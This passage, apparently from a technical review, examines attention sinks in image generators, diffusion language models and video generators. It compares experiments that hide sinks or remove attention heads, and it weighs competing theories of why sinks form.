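Of the 48,000 sinks that Wu and Summa recorded in Stable Diffusion 3, 47,999 were text tokens. Hiding only text sinks gave an LPIPS of 0.160, the same as hiding all sinks, while hiding only image sinks gave 0.037.

Wu and Summa acknowledge that part of the reason is how they score the tokens. They average over all tokens in the sequence, most of which are image tokens. The table shows the effect in an invented sequence of 4,000 image tokens and 300 text tokens.

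| Token | Attention it receives | Average over all 4,300 tokens |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Text token | 5% from every image token | 4.7% |
| Image token | 30% from every text token | 2.1% |
| Image token | 50% from each of its 40 nearest patches | 0.5% |

The text token has the highest score even though no single token gives it more than 5% of its attention. An image token that matters a lot to its neighbors, or to the text, still gets a very low score. This is because the score mostly measures what image tokens attend to, and a word can be relevant to the whole picture, while a patch is usually relevant to only a small part of it.

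The averaging can't fully explain the near-total dominance of text. An image token that attracted attention from every other patch, like the background sinks in vision transformers, would also score highly, but the method detected almost none in Stable Diffusion 3. Li, Yang and colleagues did find one in the bottom-left corner in FLUX.1, so this dominance doesn't hold for every diffusion transformer.

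Wu and Summa did not determine which text tokens are the sinks. They could be words from the prompt, markers at its start or end, or padding, which fills a short prompt to a fixed length.

### Five template tokens in Qwen-Image

The sinks in Qwen-Image are easier to identify. Its text encoder is Qwen2.5-VL, a vision-language model that takes input formatted as a chat. The software therefore wraps every prompt in a fixed template and drops the part before the prompt after encoding. This leaves five template tokens after the prompt: a marker that ends the user's turn, a line break, a marker that begins a new turn, the word "assistant" and another line break.

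These five tokens are the same for every prompt, yet on GenEval's prompts they receive 76% of the attention that image tokens place on text. That is about 19% of the image tokens' total attention, most of which goes to other image tokens. The marker that ends the user's turn is the most-attended text token in just over half of the combinations of head, layer and step.

The 76% share depends on prompt length. On DPG-Bench, whose prompts average 82 tokens, the template's share falls to 29%. Each template token still receives 7.2 times as much attention as a prompt token, slightly more than the 6.4 times on GenEval. But with only five template tokens and 82 prompt tokens, a ratio of 7.2 gives the template only about 30% of the total.

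The same pattern appears in two other generators with chat-style encoders. Template tokens receive 92% of image-to-text attention in FLUX.2, which keeps 33 of them, and 67% in Krea-2-Turbo.

The template comes after the prompt, so the text encoder could already have stored the prompt's content in it. The researchers tested this by combining the encoder's outputs for the words of one prompt with its outputs for the template tokens of another. The image still showed the object from the first prompt. They then averaged the template tokens over 100 prompts and used this average for 40 new ones. The resulting images had a median similarity of 0.99 to the originals, measured with the vision encoder DINOv3. A few images changed drastically, sometimes into a portrait of a person, which the model also produces for an empty prompt. Stronger classifier-free guidance mostly corrected these failures.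 The template tokens therefore contain almost nothing specific to the prompt when they enter the generator.

### From the prompt to the image and back

According to the template study, these nearly empty tokens acquire the object's identity inside the generator, by an indirect route:

1. In the first block, image tokens attend to the prompt and take in what the object is.
2. In the second block, template tokens attend to the image tokens and pick up the object from them.
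3. In later blocks, image tokens attend to the template tokens, which keep the object's identity available.

The main experiments run a single denoising step of a version of Qwen-Image that needs only two. The image tokens start as pure noise, so any information about the object has to come from the text during that one pass through the 60 blocks.

For the prompt "An apple", the researchers first stopped the template tokens from attending to the prompt, starting in the first layer and adding more. The apple stayed largely intact, so the template tokens don't need to get its identity directly from the prompt. The researchers then stopped the template tokens from attending to the image tokens. Doing this in the first layer alone had little effect, but doing it in the first two removed the apple. They infer that the image tokens are still noise in the first layer but contain information from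 the prompt by the second, when the template tokens can get it from them.

This is reasonable evidence that the template tokens depend on the image tokens early on, but weaker evidence that they get information about the apple from them. A template token that can't attend to the image has to put all its attention on a handful of text tokens, which never happens in normal use. So the damage could come from an abnormal hidden state rather than missing information, as it did when Parodi and colleagues set registers to zero. A fairer test would let the template tokens attend to image tokens from a banana run instead of blocking their attention to the image.

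In a second experiment, the researchers generated an apple and a banana in separate runs, then copied the queries, keys and values of selected attention heads from the banana run into the apple run. When they started with the heads that attend least to the prompt, the apple became a banana after they had copied about 18% of the 1,440 heads. Starting with the heads that attend most to the prompt did not produce a banana and pushed the image toward the default portrait. This is evidence against the object coming from repeated attention to the prompt, because the heads that attend most to its words should then matter most.

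The result shows that strong attention to the prompt is a poor guide to which heads determine the object. It doesn't show that the template tokens contain it, because the copied queries, keys and values include those of the image tokens. In an appendix, the researchers separate the two by copying only one group of text tokens at a time:

- Copying the template tokens changed the image drastically after only a fraction of the blocks.
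- Copying the prompt tokens left the apple almost unchanged until nearly all the blocks were included.
- Neither produced a banana, even with every block included.

The template tokens matter more than the prompt tokens at most depths. But template tokens from a banana run push the image toward the default portrait rather than a banana, which suggests that they don't hold the object's identity by themselves. The researchers conclude that the prompt tokens, and especially the image tokens, also carry part of the identity.

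The timing is another difficulty, because the object is largely settled before the template tokens become strong sinks. Image tokens give the template tokens almost no attention in the first block. This attention reaches half its later level only at block 11 and peaks around block 20. Yet among the heads that turned the apple into a banana, those in the first ten blocks were enough by themselves, while those in blocks 11 to 50 left the image almost unchanged. The template tokens could still help maintain the object afterward, as the third step proposes, but the study doesn't report a direct test of this, which would be to stop image tokens from attending to them.

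### Removing whole heads

Having found that attention to the prompt is often unnecessary, the researchers also removed some of it to reduce computation. They switched off the 360 heads, a quarter of the total, in which image tokens attend most to the prompt. They did this only in the last 80% of denoising steps, since the early steps determine what the image shows. This reduced the computation for joint attention by 0.25 × 0.8 = 20%, and the GenEval score fell from 76.1 to 74.7.

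The heads do contribute, because without them the pictures changed considerably (an LPIPS of 0.39) and HPSv3, a newer preference score, fell from 9.56 to 8.76. Switching off 216 heads saves 12% and harms the results much less, with scores of 75.8 on GenEval and 9.47 on HPSv3.

For 288 heads, the researchers compared three ways of choosing them.

| Heads switched off | GenEval | HPSv3 |
| --- | --- | --- |
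| None | 76.1 | 9.56 |
| Most attention on the prompt | 75.5 | 9.29 |
| Most attention on the template | 69.6 | 8.03 |
| Random | 51.3 | 4.86 |

They cite the second and third rows as evidence that the heads attending to the template contribute more, but the last row suggests otherwise. Removing the heads with the most attention on the template lowered the score by 6.5 points, while removing random heads lowered it by almost 25. By this test, heads that attend to sinks are much more dispensable than the average head, as one would expect if many of them are no-ops.

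Random selection also includes heads in which image tokens attend to each other, and the study found that removing even a small fraction of those breaks the picture into unrelated patches. So the comparison is mainly evidence that those heads are vital. Which removal does more damage may also depend on the model. In Z-Image, Li, Yang and colleagues found that removing the 50 heads with the strongest sinks did slightly more damage than removing 50 random ones.

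### Do the results conflict?

A model can do without a token that carries information if it has the same information elsewhere. *Padding Tone* (2025) found this pattern in FLUX's padding tokens, which, like the template tokens, have almost no content when they leave the text encoder but gain some inside the generator. The researchers replaced the prompt tokens, the padding tokens or both with the corresponding tokens from a run on an empty prompt, before every attention block and at every step. They then used CLIP to compare the resulting image with the prompt and with the original image.

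| Text tokens left in place | Match to the prompt | Similarity to the original image |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prompt and padding | 0.33 | 1.00 |
| Prompt only | 0.33 | 0.91 |
| Padding only | 0.22 | 0.72 |
| Neither | 0.10 | 0.46 |

The third row shows that the padding carries information about the picture, since the match is far better than with neither. The second shows that the prompt match doesn't depend on this information, although the image changes somewhat. Hiding the sinks in Stable Diffusion 3 also changed the picture but not the prompt match. *Padding Tone* reports that padding also acts as a register in Stable Diffusion 3, so some of Wu and Summa's sinks may be padding tokens that carry visual information that isn't needed to match the prompt.

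The table shows that losing the prompt entirely lowers CLIP-T by 0.23 in FLUX, so a change of 0.001 in that model is less than half a percent of the possible loss.

The two main studies also tested different things. Stable Diffusion 3 uses CLIP and T5 as text encoders, with no chat template, so it has no exact counterpart to Qwen-Image's five tokens. Wu and Summa mostly hid one token per head, in one layer. If a model has several interchangeable sinks, the attention freed from one can move to the next, as it did in the *VisiPruner* example. The template study altered all five tokens together across many layers, which would reveal a function they share that hiding one token at a time could easily miss.

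The measures explain only part of the disagreement. CLIP-T might well miss two ovens becoming three, or a color moving to the wrong object. When Li, Yang and colleagues removed three sinks from FLUX.1, GenEval fell from 67.1 to 64.8 while HPS-v2 hardly changed, so errors of this kind may well have gone unnoticed in Stable Diffusion 3. But the template study is about the identity of the main object, and CLIP-T would very likely detect an apple turning into a portrait. If the top sink in layer 12 of Stable Diffusion 3 were essential for keeping the object, removing it should have lowered the CLIP-T score.

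The results therefore seem compatible. Removing a generator's most-attended token in one layer can leave the subject of the picture intact, even if Qwen-Image relies on a group of such tokens across all its layers. The template study's swaps suggest that the image tokens in Qwen-Image also carry much of the same information.

The most useful next experiment would apply Wu and Summa's intervention to Qwen-Image. Researchers could stop image tokens from attending to one template token and then to all five, first in a single block and then in every block after the second, and score the results with both GenEval and CLIP-T. A second version would leave attention intact and replace the template tokens' hidden states in each block with their average over many prompts. The template study averaged them only at the encoder's output, before the tokens had picked up any information from the image. If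 the apple still appeared after averaging in every block but disappeared when attention was blocked, the model would need only a constant from the template tokens. If it disappeared in both cases, the template tokens would be carrying information about the apple that the rest of the model can't replace.

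## Does the type of data or the direction of attention decide how sinks behave?

The strongest sink in a language model is usually the first token, and the model breaks down without it. Neither is true of Stable Diffusion 3. One possible reason is that language models process text, while image generators process images. Another is the direction of attention, which is causal in most language models and bidirectional in most image generators.

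Some models reverse the usual pairing of text with causal attention and images with bidirectional attention. Diffusion language models generate text with bidirectional attention, starting from a row of mask tokens (blank placeholders) and filling them in over many steps. Rulli, Petruzzi and colleagues compared three of these models with an ordinary language model in *Attention Sinks in Diffusion Language Models* (2025). Infinity-2B generates images with causal attention, and Li, Yang and colleagues compared it with FLUX.1 and Z-Image.

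The table gives one model for each combination. The text scores are accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems.

| | Text | Images |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Causal attention | Llama-3.1-8B: the sink is usually the first token. Hiding one sink cuts accuracy from 85% to 2%. | Infinity-2B: the first token is the strongest sink in 38% of heads. Removing it cuts GenEval from 64.56 to 11.37. |
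| Bidirectional attention | LLaDA-8B: the sinks move during generation. Hiding one cuts accuracy from 76% to 75%. | FLUX.1: the sinks are text tokens and an image corner. Removing three cuts GenEval from 67.14 to 64.81. |

The results differ far more between rows than between columns, which suggests that the direction of attention matters more than the type of data. But the rows also differ in how the models generate. Llama and Infinity finalize each piece of output before producing the next, while LLaDA can fill in a difficult word later and FLUX.1 revises the whole image at every step. The two image results also have separate problems.

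### Hiding sinks in text

Rulli and colleagues looked for sinks in every head and layer of the diffusion language models. At each step, they hid the tokens that had received the most attention in the previous step. For Llama, they identified sinks using only the last token's attention. The table shows GSM8K accuracy in percent.

| Sinks hidden | Llama-3.1-8B (causal) | LLaDA-8B | Dream-7B | MMaDA-8B |
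| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 85 | 76 | 82 | 54 |
| 1 | 2 | 75 | 79 | 53 |
| 5 | 2 | 73 | 78 | 54 |
| 10 | 1 | 55 | 75 | 37 |

Hiding one sink lowered Llama's score on HumanEval, a set of programming problems, from 66% to zero, while LLaDA's stayed at 37%. Hiding ten sinks lowered LLaDA's score on GSM8K by 21 points, so diffusion language models still need some of these tokens.

In LLaDA, whitespace and mask tokens each made up about 37% of the sinks, which drifted to the right as the model filled in the text. In Dream, sinks often started at the rightmost mask token and moved left. This movement complicates the test, because a mask based on the previous step misses a sink that has just moved. MMaDA's sinks largely avoid this problem because they mostly stay in place, and hiding one still lowered the score by only a point. They also show that bidirectional attention allows sinks to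 move but doesn't force them to.

Dream started from the weights of an ordinary language model and was trained further with bidirectional attention. If the original model depended on its first token as Llama does, that dependence largely disappeared even though the data was still text.

Rulli and colleagues' own explanation, however, also involves the order in which words are filled in. At each step, a diffusion language model fills in only the words it is most confident about. Hiding a sink probably makes it less confident about the words that depend on the sink, so it fills them in later. Llama can't postpone words this way. One could separate the effects of attention and order by hiding sinks and measuring how well LLaDA predicts all the masked words in a single pass.

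Some causal language models also keep working without a start token. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (2025) compares models trained with and without a fixed one. When a model had always seen the start token in training, leaving it out removed the sink almost completely and raised the loss from 2.69 to 7.56 (a perplexity of about 1,900 instead of 15). A model trained without a fixed start token formed a somewhat weaker sink on whatever token came first, and its loss was 2.70 without a start token and 2.69 with one. Causal models seem to be fragile when they rely on one particular token that was always present in training.

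The sink in a causal model doesn't have to be at the start. *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes* (2026) reports that when one token in a text was replaced with an end-of-sequence marker, the strongest sink in standard models moved to the marker in 88% to 95% of tests. So a token's identity matters as well as its position, much as in LLaDA.

The cleanest evidence on the direction of attention comes from very small models. *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (2025) describes two-layer networks trained on sequences in which position carried no information. With a causal mask, the sink formed on the first token. When only the mask was changed, to one that treats the first few tokens as a shared prefix, sinks formed on all of those tokens. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* (2025) suggests that the first token becomes a sink because every later token can attend to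 it and it receives nothing from the others.

### A fixed sink for diffusion language models

Researchers can also give a bidirectional model a token with this special status. In *One Token Is Enough*, Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026) added a token that attends only to itself, while all other tokens can attend to it. They suspected that moving sinks make diffusion language models unstable and that a fixed sink would help.

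They trained small diffusion language models in three versions: with the extra token, without it, and with gated attention. The table shows average scores over eight benchmarks, which cover common sense, reading and math.

| Model | Unmodified | Extra sink token | Gated attention |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 billion parameters, from Qwen2.5 | 40.6 | 45.8 | 42.9 |
| 1.5 billion parameters, from Qwen2.5 | 53.9 | 55.4 | 47.2 |
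| 0.5 billion parameters, from scratch | 34.4 | 39.9 | 37.7 |

The extra token helped in all three cases, though much less in the larger model. It took a large share of the attention in the middle layers and had a much shorter value vector than other tokens. Placing it at the end of the sequence worked about as well as placing it at the front, and using two or four such tokens gave almost no further improvement.

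In the most telling test, the token's value vector was fixed at zero in every layer, so the token could only provide a place for attention to go. The gains were about the same. On one set of science questions, the score was 55.7% with the value vector fixed at zero, 55.5% with the original token, and 44.7% without the token. This is strong evidence that these models benefit from an explicit no-op.

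The new token's benefit is weaker evidence that the movement of the old sinks was the problem. Natural sinks have value vectors about 31% as long as those of normal tokens in LLaDA, and 40% as long in Dream, so a head that put all its weight on a LLaDA sink would still have a nonzero output. The new token may therefore help because it is emptier than the old sinks, rather than because it stays in one place. Testing an empty token that changes position at every step would help separate these explanations.

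Deleting the extra token from a trained bidirectional model would also test fragility. If this ruined the model, as deleting the start token ruins a causal one, dependence on a fixed token would explain the difference between the rows better than the direction of attention does.

### Where the sinks are in image generators

Li, Yang and colleagues counted how often particular positions were the strongest sink in a head, or among its five strongest.

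| Model | Position | Strongest sink | Among the five strongest |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Infinity-2B | First token | 37.5% | 100% |
| FLUX.1 | First token | 0.3% | 0.6% |
| | Eighth text token | 13.0% | 32.3% |
| | Last text token, next to the image | 6.1% | 23.1% |
| | Bottom-left image corner | 3.0% | 18.3% |
| Z-Image | First token (top-left image corner) | 0.5% | 0.7% |
| | First text token, next to the image | 10.9% | 21.3% |
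| | Fourteenth text token | 11.6% | 32.5% |

FLUX.1 puts the text before the image and Z-Image puts it after, but in both models sinks form at the boundary between text and image rather than at the start of the sequence. In Infinity, sinks tend to form at the first token. Image data alone can't explain this, because all three models generate images. This fits the results from the small text networks.

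The removal test is harder to interpret because Infinity's first token represents the entire image. Infinity draws the image at 13 scales, from coarse to fine, and the first scale consists of only this token. Li, Yang and colleagues removed it from a chosen scale onward. They seem to number the scales from 0 to 12, so their earliest removal starts at the second scale. ImageReward is a model that predicts human preferences.

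| Removal starts at | GenEval | DPG-Bench | ImageReward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Never | 64.56 | 81.84 | 0.98 |
| Second scale | 11.37 | 20.31 | −0.81 |
| Third scale | 22.78 | 35.73 | −0.35 |
| Fourth scale | 53.82 | 65.45 | 0.46 |
| Fifth scale | 62.90 | 73.87 | 0.85 |
| Ninth scale | 63.35 | 78.23 | 0.97 |

When Infinity generates the second scale, the first token is the only part of the image that exists. Removing it then deletes the rough version that later scales should refine. A few scales later, other tokens contain a better version of the image, and the first token matters much less. If the first token served only to absorb surplus attention, it should be needed at every scale, unless other tokens had become good substitutes by the later scales.

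Another experiment suggests that the token's content matters. Li, Yang and colleagues set the sinks' value vectors to zero in the 50 heads with the strongest sinks. If the sinks were no-ops, this would change almost nothing. Infinity's scores fell by an average of 5.5%, compared with 0.7% for FLUX.1 and 0.6% for Z-Image. Strongly discouraging attention to the same sinks lowered Infinity's scores by only 2.8%.

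The collapse to 11.37 is therefore poor evidence that causal attention makes a model dependent on its *sink*. Li, Yang and colleagues also interpret their results cautiously, as a measure of how sensitive the model is to a token with several roles. A more decisive test would replace Infinity's first token with its average over many prompts, which would keep a sink in place but remove the sketch of the particular image.

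The FLUX.1 result has the opposite weakness: the removal was incomplete. The three tokens are the strongest sinks in only 22% of heads, so most heads still had their strongest sink. The same three tokens were also removed every time, although the positions of the sinks in FLUX.1 vary with the prompt. They varied strongly in 7% of heads on GenEval and in 92% on DPG-Bench, which has longer prompts. This may be why removing the three tokens lowered the GenEval score by 2.3 points but slightly raised the DPG-Bench score, from 83.67 to 84.19. The Stable Diffusion 3 result is better evidence for this cell because Wu and Summa identified the sinks again at every step, although they hid them in at most three layers.

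Removing whole heads gives weaker evidence about sinks, because it deletes everything those heads output. Removing the 50 heads with the strongest sinks from Z-Image lowered its GenEval score from 76.2 to 72.9. Removing 50 random heads lowered it to 74.0, and removing the 50 heads with the weakest sinks lowered it to 74.3. About two thirds of the first drop therefore comes from losing any 50 heads, and the rest could come from something else the strongest-sink heads do.

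The register that Li, Yang and colleagues added to FLUX.1 took over very little of the sinks' role. A likely reason is that the original weights were frozen, so the existing heads couldn't adapt to the register. *MiniMax Sparse Attention* (2026) reports a similar result for a causal language model with a learned sink, so this isn't limited to image generators. The new sink absorbed much of the attention in some heads, but the first token remained the main sink in others.

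### Early frames in video generators

Causal video generators are a second case of causal attention applied to images. They produce a video in short chunks and attend only to a window of recent frames to save memory. Many also keep the first frames permanently, a technique their developers borrowed from language models and call a *frame sink*.

In *LongLive* (2025), a window of nine compressed frames plus three permanent ones kept subjects and backgrounds almost as consistent as a window of 21. Each compressed frame covers several frames of video. Short windows without the permanent frames made the video less consistent, but it didn't collapse. The permanent frames became effective only after training on long videos, whereas keeping Llama-2's first four tokens restored its predictions without any such training.

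In *Disen-Forcing*, Yu, Hayakawa and colleagues (2026) argue that these frames aren't sinks of the kind found in language models. They found that most heads in several causal video generators attend mainly to the frame the model is generating. Only a small group, which they call anchor heads, attends persistently to the first frame. Masking the 20% of heads that attend most to the first frame made the subject's appearance drift within five seconds, while masking the same number of randomly chosen other heads caused no visible drift.

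They suggest two reasons for the difference from text. The first is that neighboring frames are much more alike than neighboring words. The second is that a video generator works on a noisy version of the frame it has to produce, whereas a language model predicts a word that isn't in its input yet. This second reason concerns the training task rather than the type of data or the direction of attention.

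Other studies support the view that early frames carry content:

- *LoL* (2026) describes videos that abruptly jump back to their opening frames. A token that contributed nothing couldn't cause this.
- *LongLive-2.0* (2026) reports that a single set of permanent frames fails when a video has several shots, because each shot needs its own reference.
- In *Past- and Future-Informed KV Cache Policy with Salience Estimation* (2026), removing the frame sink made long videos only marginally worse. That system also estimates which older tokens are worth keeping, so some of them may have replaced the missing frames.

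So causal attention to images doesn't always make the first token indispensable to the model. Early frames can also have a special role without causal attention. Yu and colleagues derived a causal model from a bidirectional one, and found a similar division of heads in the bidirectional model. *RainFusion2.0* (2025) reports that bidirectional video generators also lose quality when attention involving the first frame is left out.

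The direction of attention seems to strongly influence where sinks form. The harm from removing a sink depends more on whether the token has content of its own and whether other tokens can replace it. Data type matters indirectly, because an image generator's first token or frame often contains part of the picture, while a start token in text has no content.

### What the theories of sinks predict

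If sinks are no-ops, they should have short value vectors in every kind of model, and setting those vectors to zero should do little harm. Hiding a sink should do harm only when no other nearly empty token is available. LLaDA has many mask tokens that can take its place, whereas a text model trained with a fixed start token may have nothing comparable. The theory doesn't fit Infinity, where zeroing the values did noticeable harm, or the early frames of videos. Those tokens attract attention partly because of what they contain.

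Ran-Milo (2026) proves a version of the no-op idea for one task in *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers*. Each sequence has an empty start token, ordinary tokens with random content, and one trigger token. At the trigger, the model must output the average of all tokens so far, including the trigger but excluding the start token. At every other position, it must output zero. For example, if the start token is followed by 2, 6 and a trigger with the value 1, the correct outputs are 0, 0, 0 and 3.

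For any positive ε and δ, however small, the theorem covers every single-layer softmax model that solves the task with a small enough worst-case error. With probability at least 1 − δ, such a model puts at least 1 − ε of its attention weight on the start token at every position except the trigger.

The proof works by contradiction:

1. Suppose the model places noticeable weight on an ordinary token at a position where the output must be zero. That token's value vector must then be close to zero.
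2. Because the content is random and continuous, this must also hold for other tokens with clearly different content.
3. Put two such tokens, one at a time, in front of a trigger. The correct averages differ, but the model's outputs can't reflect the difference, because both value vectors are nearly zero. The error therefore can't be small.

For models with several layers, the theorem guarantees only that at least one layer has a sink at some position. Ran-Milo also proves that attention without the sum-to-one rule can solve the task with no weight on the start token. In experiments with sequences of 16 tokens, softmax models formed strong sinks, while models without the rule formed none.

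The proof assumes causal attention and a start token without content, so it applies directly only to the first cell of the table. The reasoning suggests that bidirectional softmax models also need somewhere to put surplus attention weight, but that any token without content could receive it. It gives no reason to expect a sink on Infinity's first token, which has content.

Sun, Canziani and colleagues emphasize architecture instead. Because the first token in a causal model attends only to itself, the early attention layers transform it in the same fixed way in every text, moving it toward a direction that a feed-forward block amplifies enormously. In the seven language models they tested, at least 98% of vocabulary items developed massive activations when placed first. Periods and line breaks can also develop them because they attend mostly to themselves in the early layers.

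They also show that training conditions can separate the two effects. When they trained a model only on predictions with at least about 1,000 tokens of preceding text, the sink ratio fell from 46.0% to 13.0%, while the largest activation grew from 3,818 to 38,470. Perplexity stayed at 10.1. With a gate on each channel of the attention output, the sink ratio fell to 4.5% and perplexity was 10.0.

This is consistent with Ran-Milo's theorem, which applies to attention without gates and allows a multi-layer model to have very few sinks. The details of the mechanism also vary among causal language models. *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (2026) traces GPT-2's sink to a learned bias in the queries and to the way the first layer processes position.

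The next table extends all three theories to the four cells. Most entries outside causal text are inferences, because the theories were developed for language models.

| | Sinks as no-ops | Ran-Milo's theorem | Isolation of the first token |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Causal text | Short value vectors; harm if nothing can replace the sink | A sink on the start token somewhere in the model | A sink with massive activations on the first token |
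| Bidirectional text | Short value vectors; little harm if there are other empty tokens | Not covered; any empty token could serve | No fixed position; sinks on tokens that attend mostly to themselves |
| Causal images | Little harm from zeroing the sink's values | Not covered if the first token has content | A strong sink on a single first token, a weaker one on a first chunk of many tokens |
| Bidirectional images | Same as bidirectional text | Not covered; any empty token could serve | No preference for the first token |

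The last column best predicts where sinks form. It also explains the difference between Infinity, whose first scale is one isolated token, and the video generators, whose first chunk consists of many patches that can attend to each other. It would also explain why Zhang, Xie and colleagues' extra token works so well, since their mask isolates it in the same way. But it doesn't predict how much removing a sink will hurt the model, which the no-op view predicts better in text.

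The link between sinks and massive activations is untested in most of the table. In Stable Diffusion 3, every image token has massive activations but nearly all the sinks are text tokens, so massive activations in image tokens don't create sinks there. In Z-Image, Starodubcev and colleagues found high norms only in text tokens, and Li, Yang and colleagues found that the most frequent sinks are also text tokens. If these are the same tokens, the link may still hold in some bidirectional image generators.
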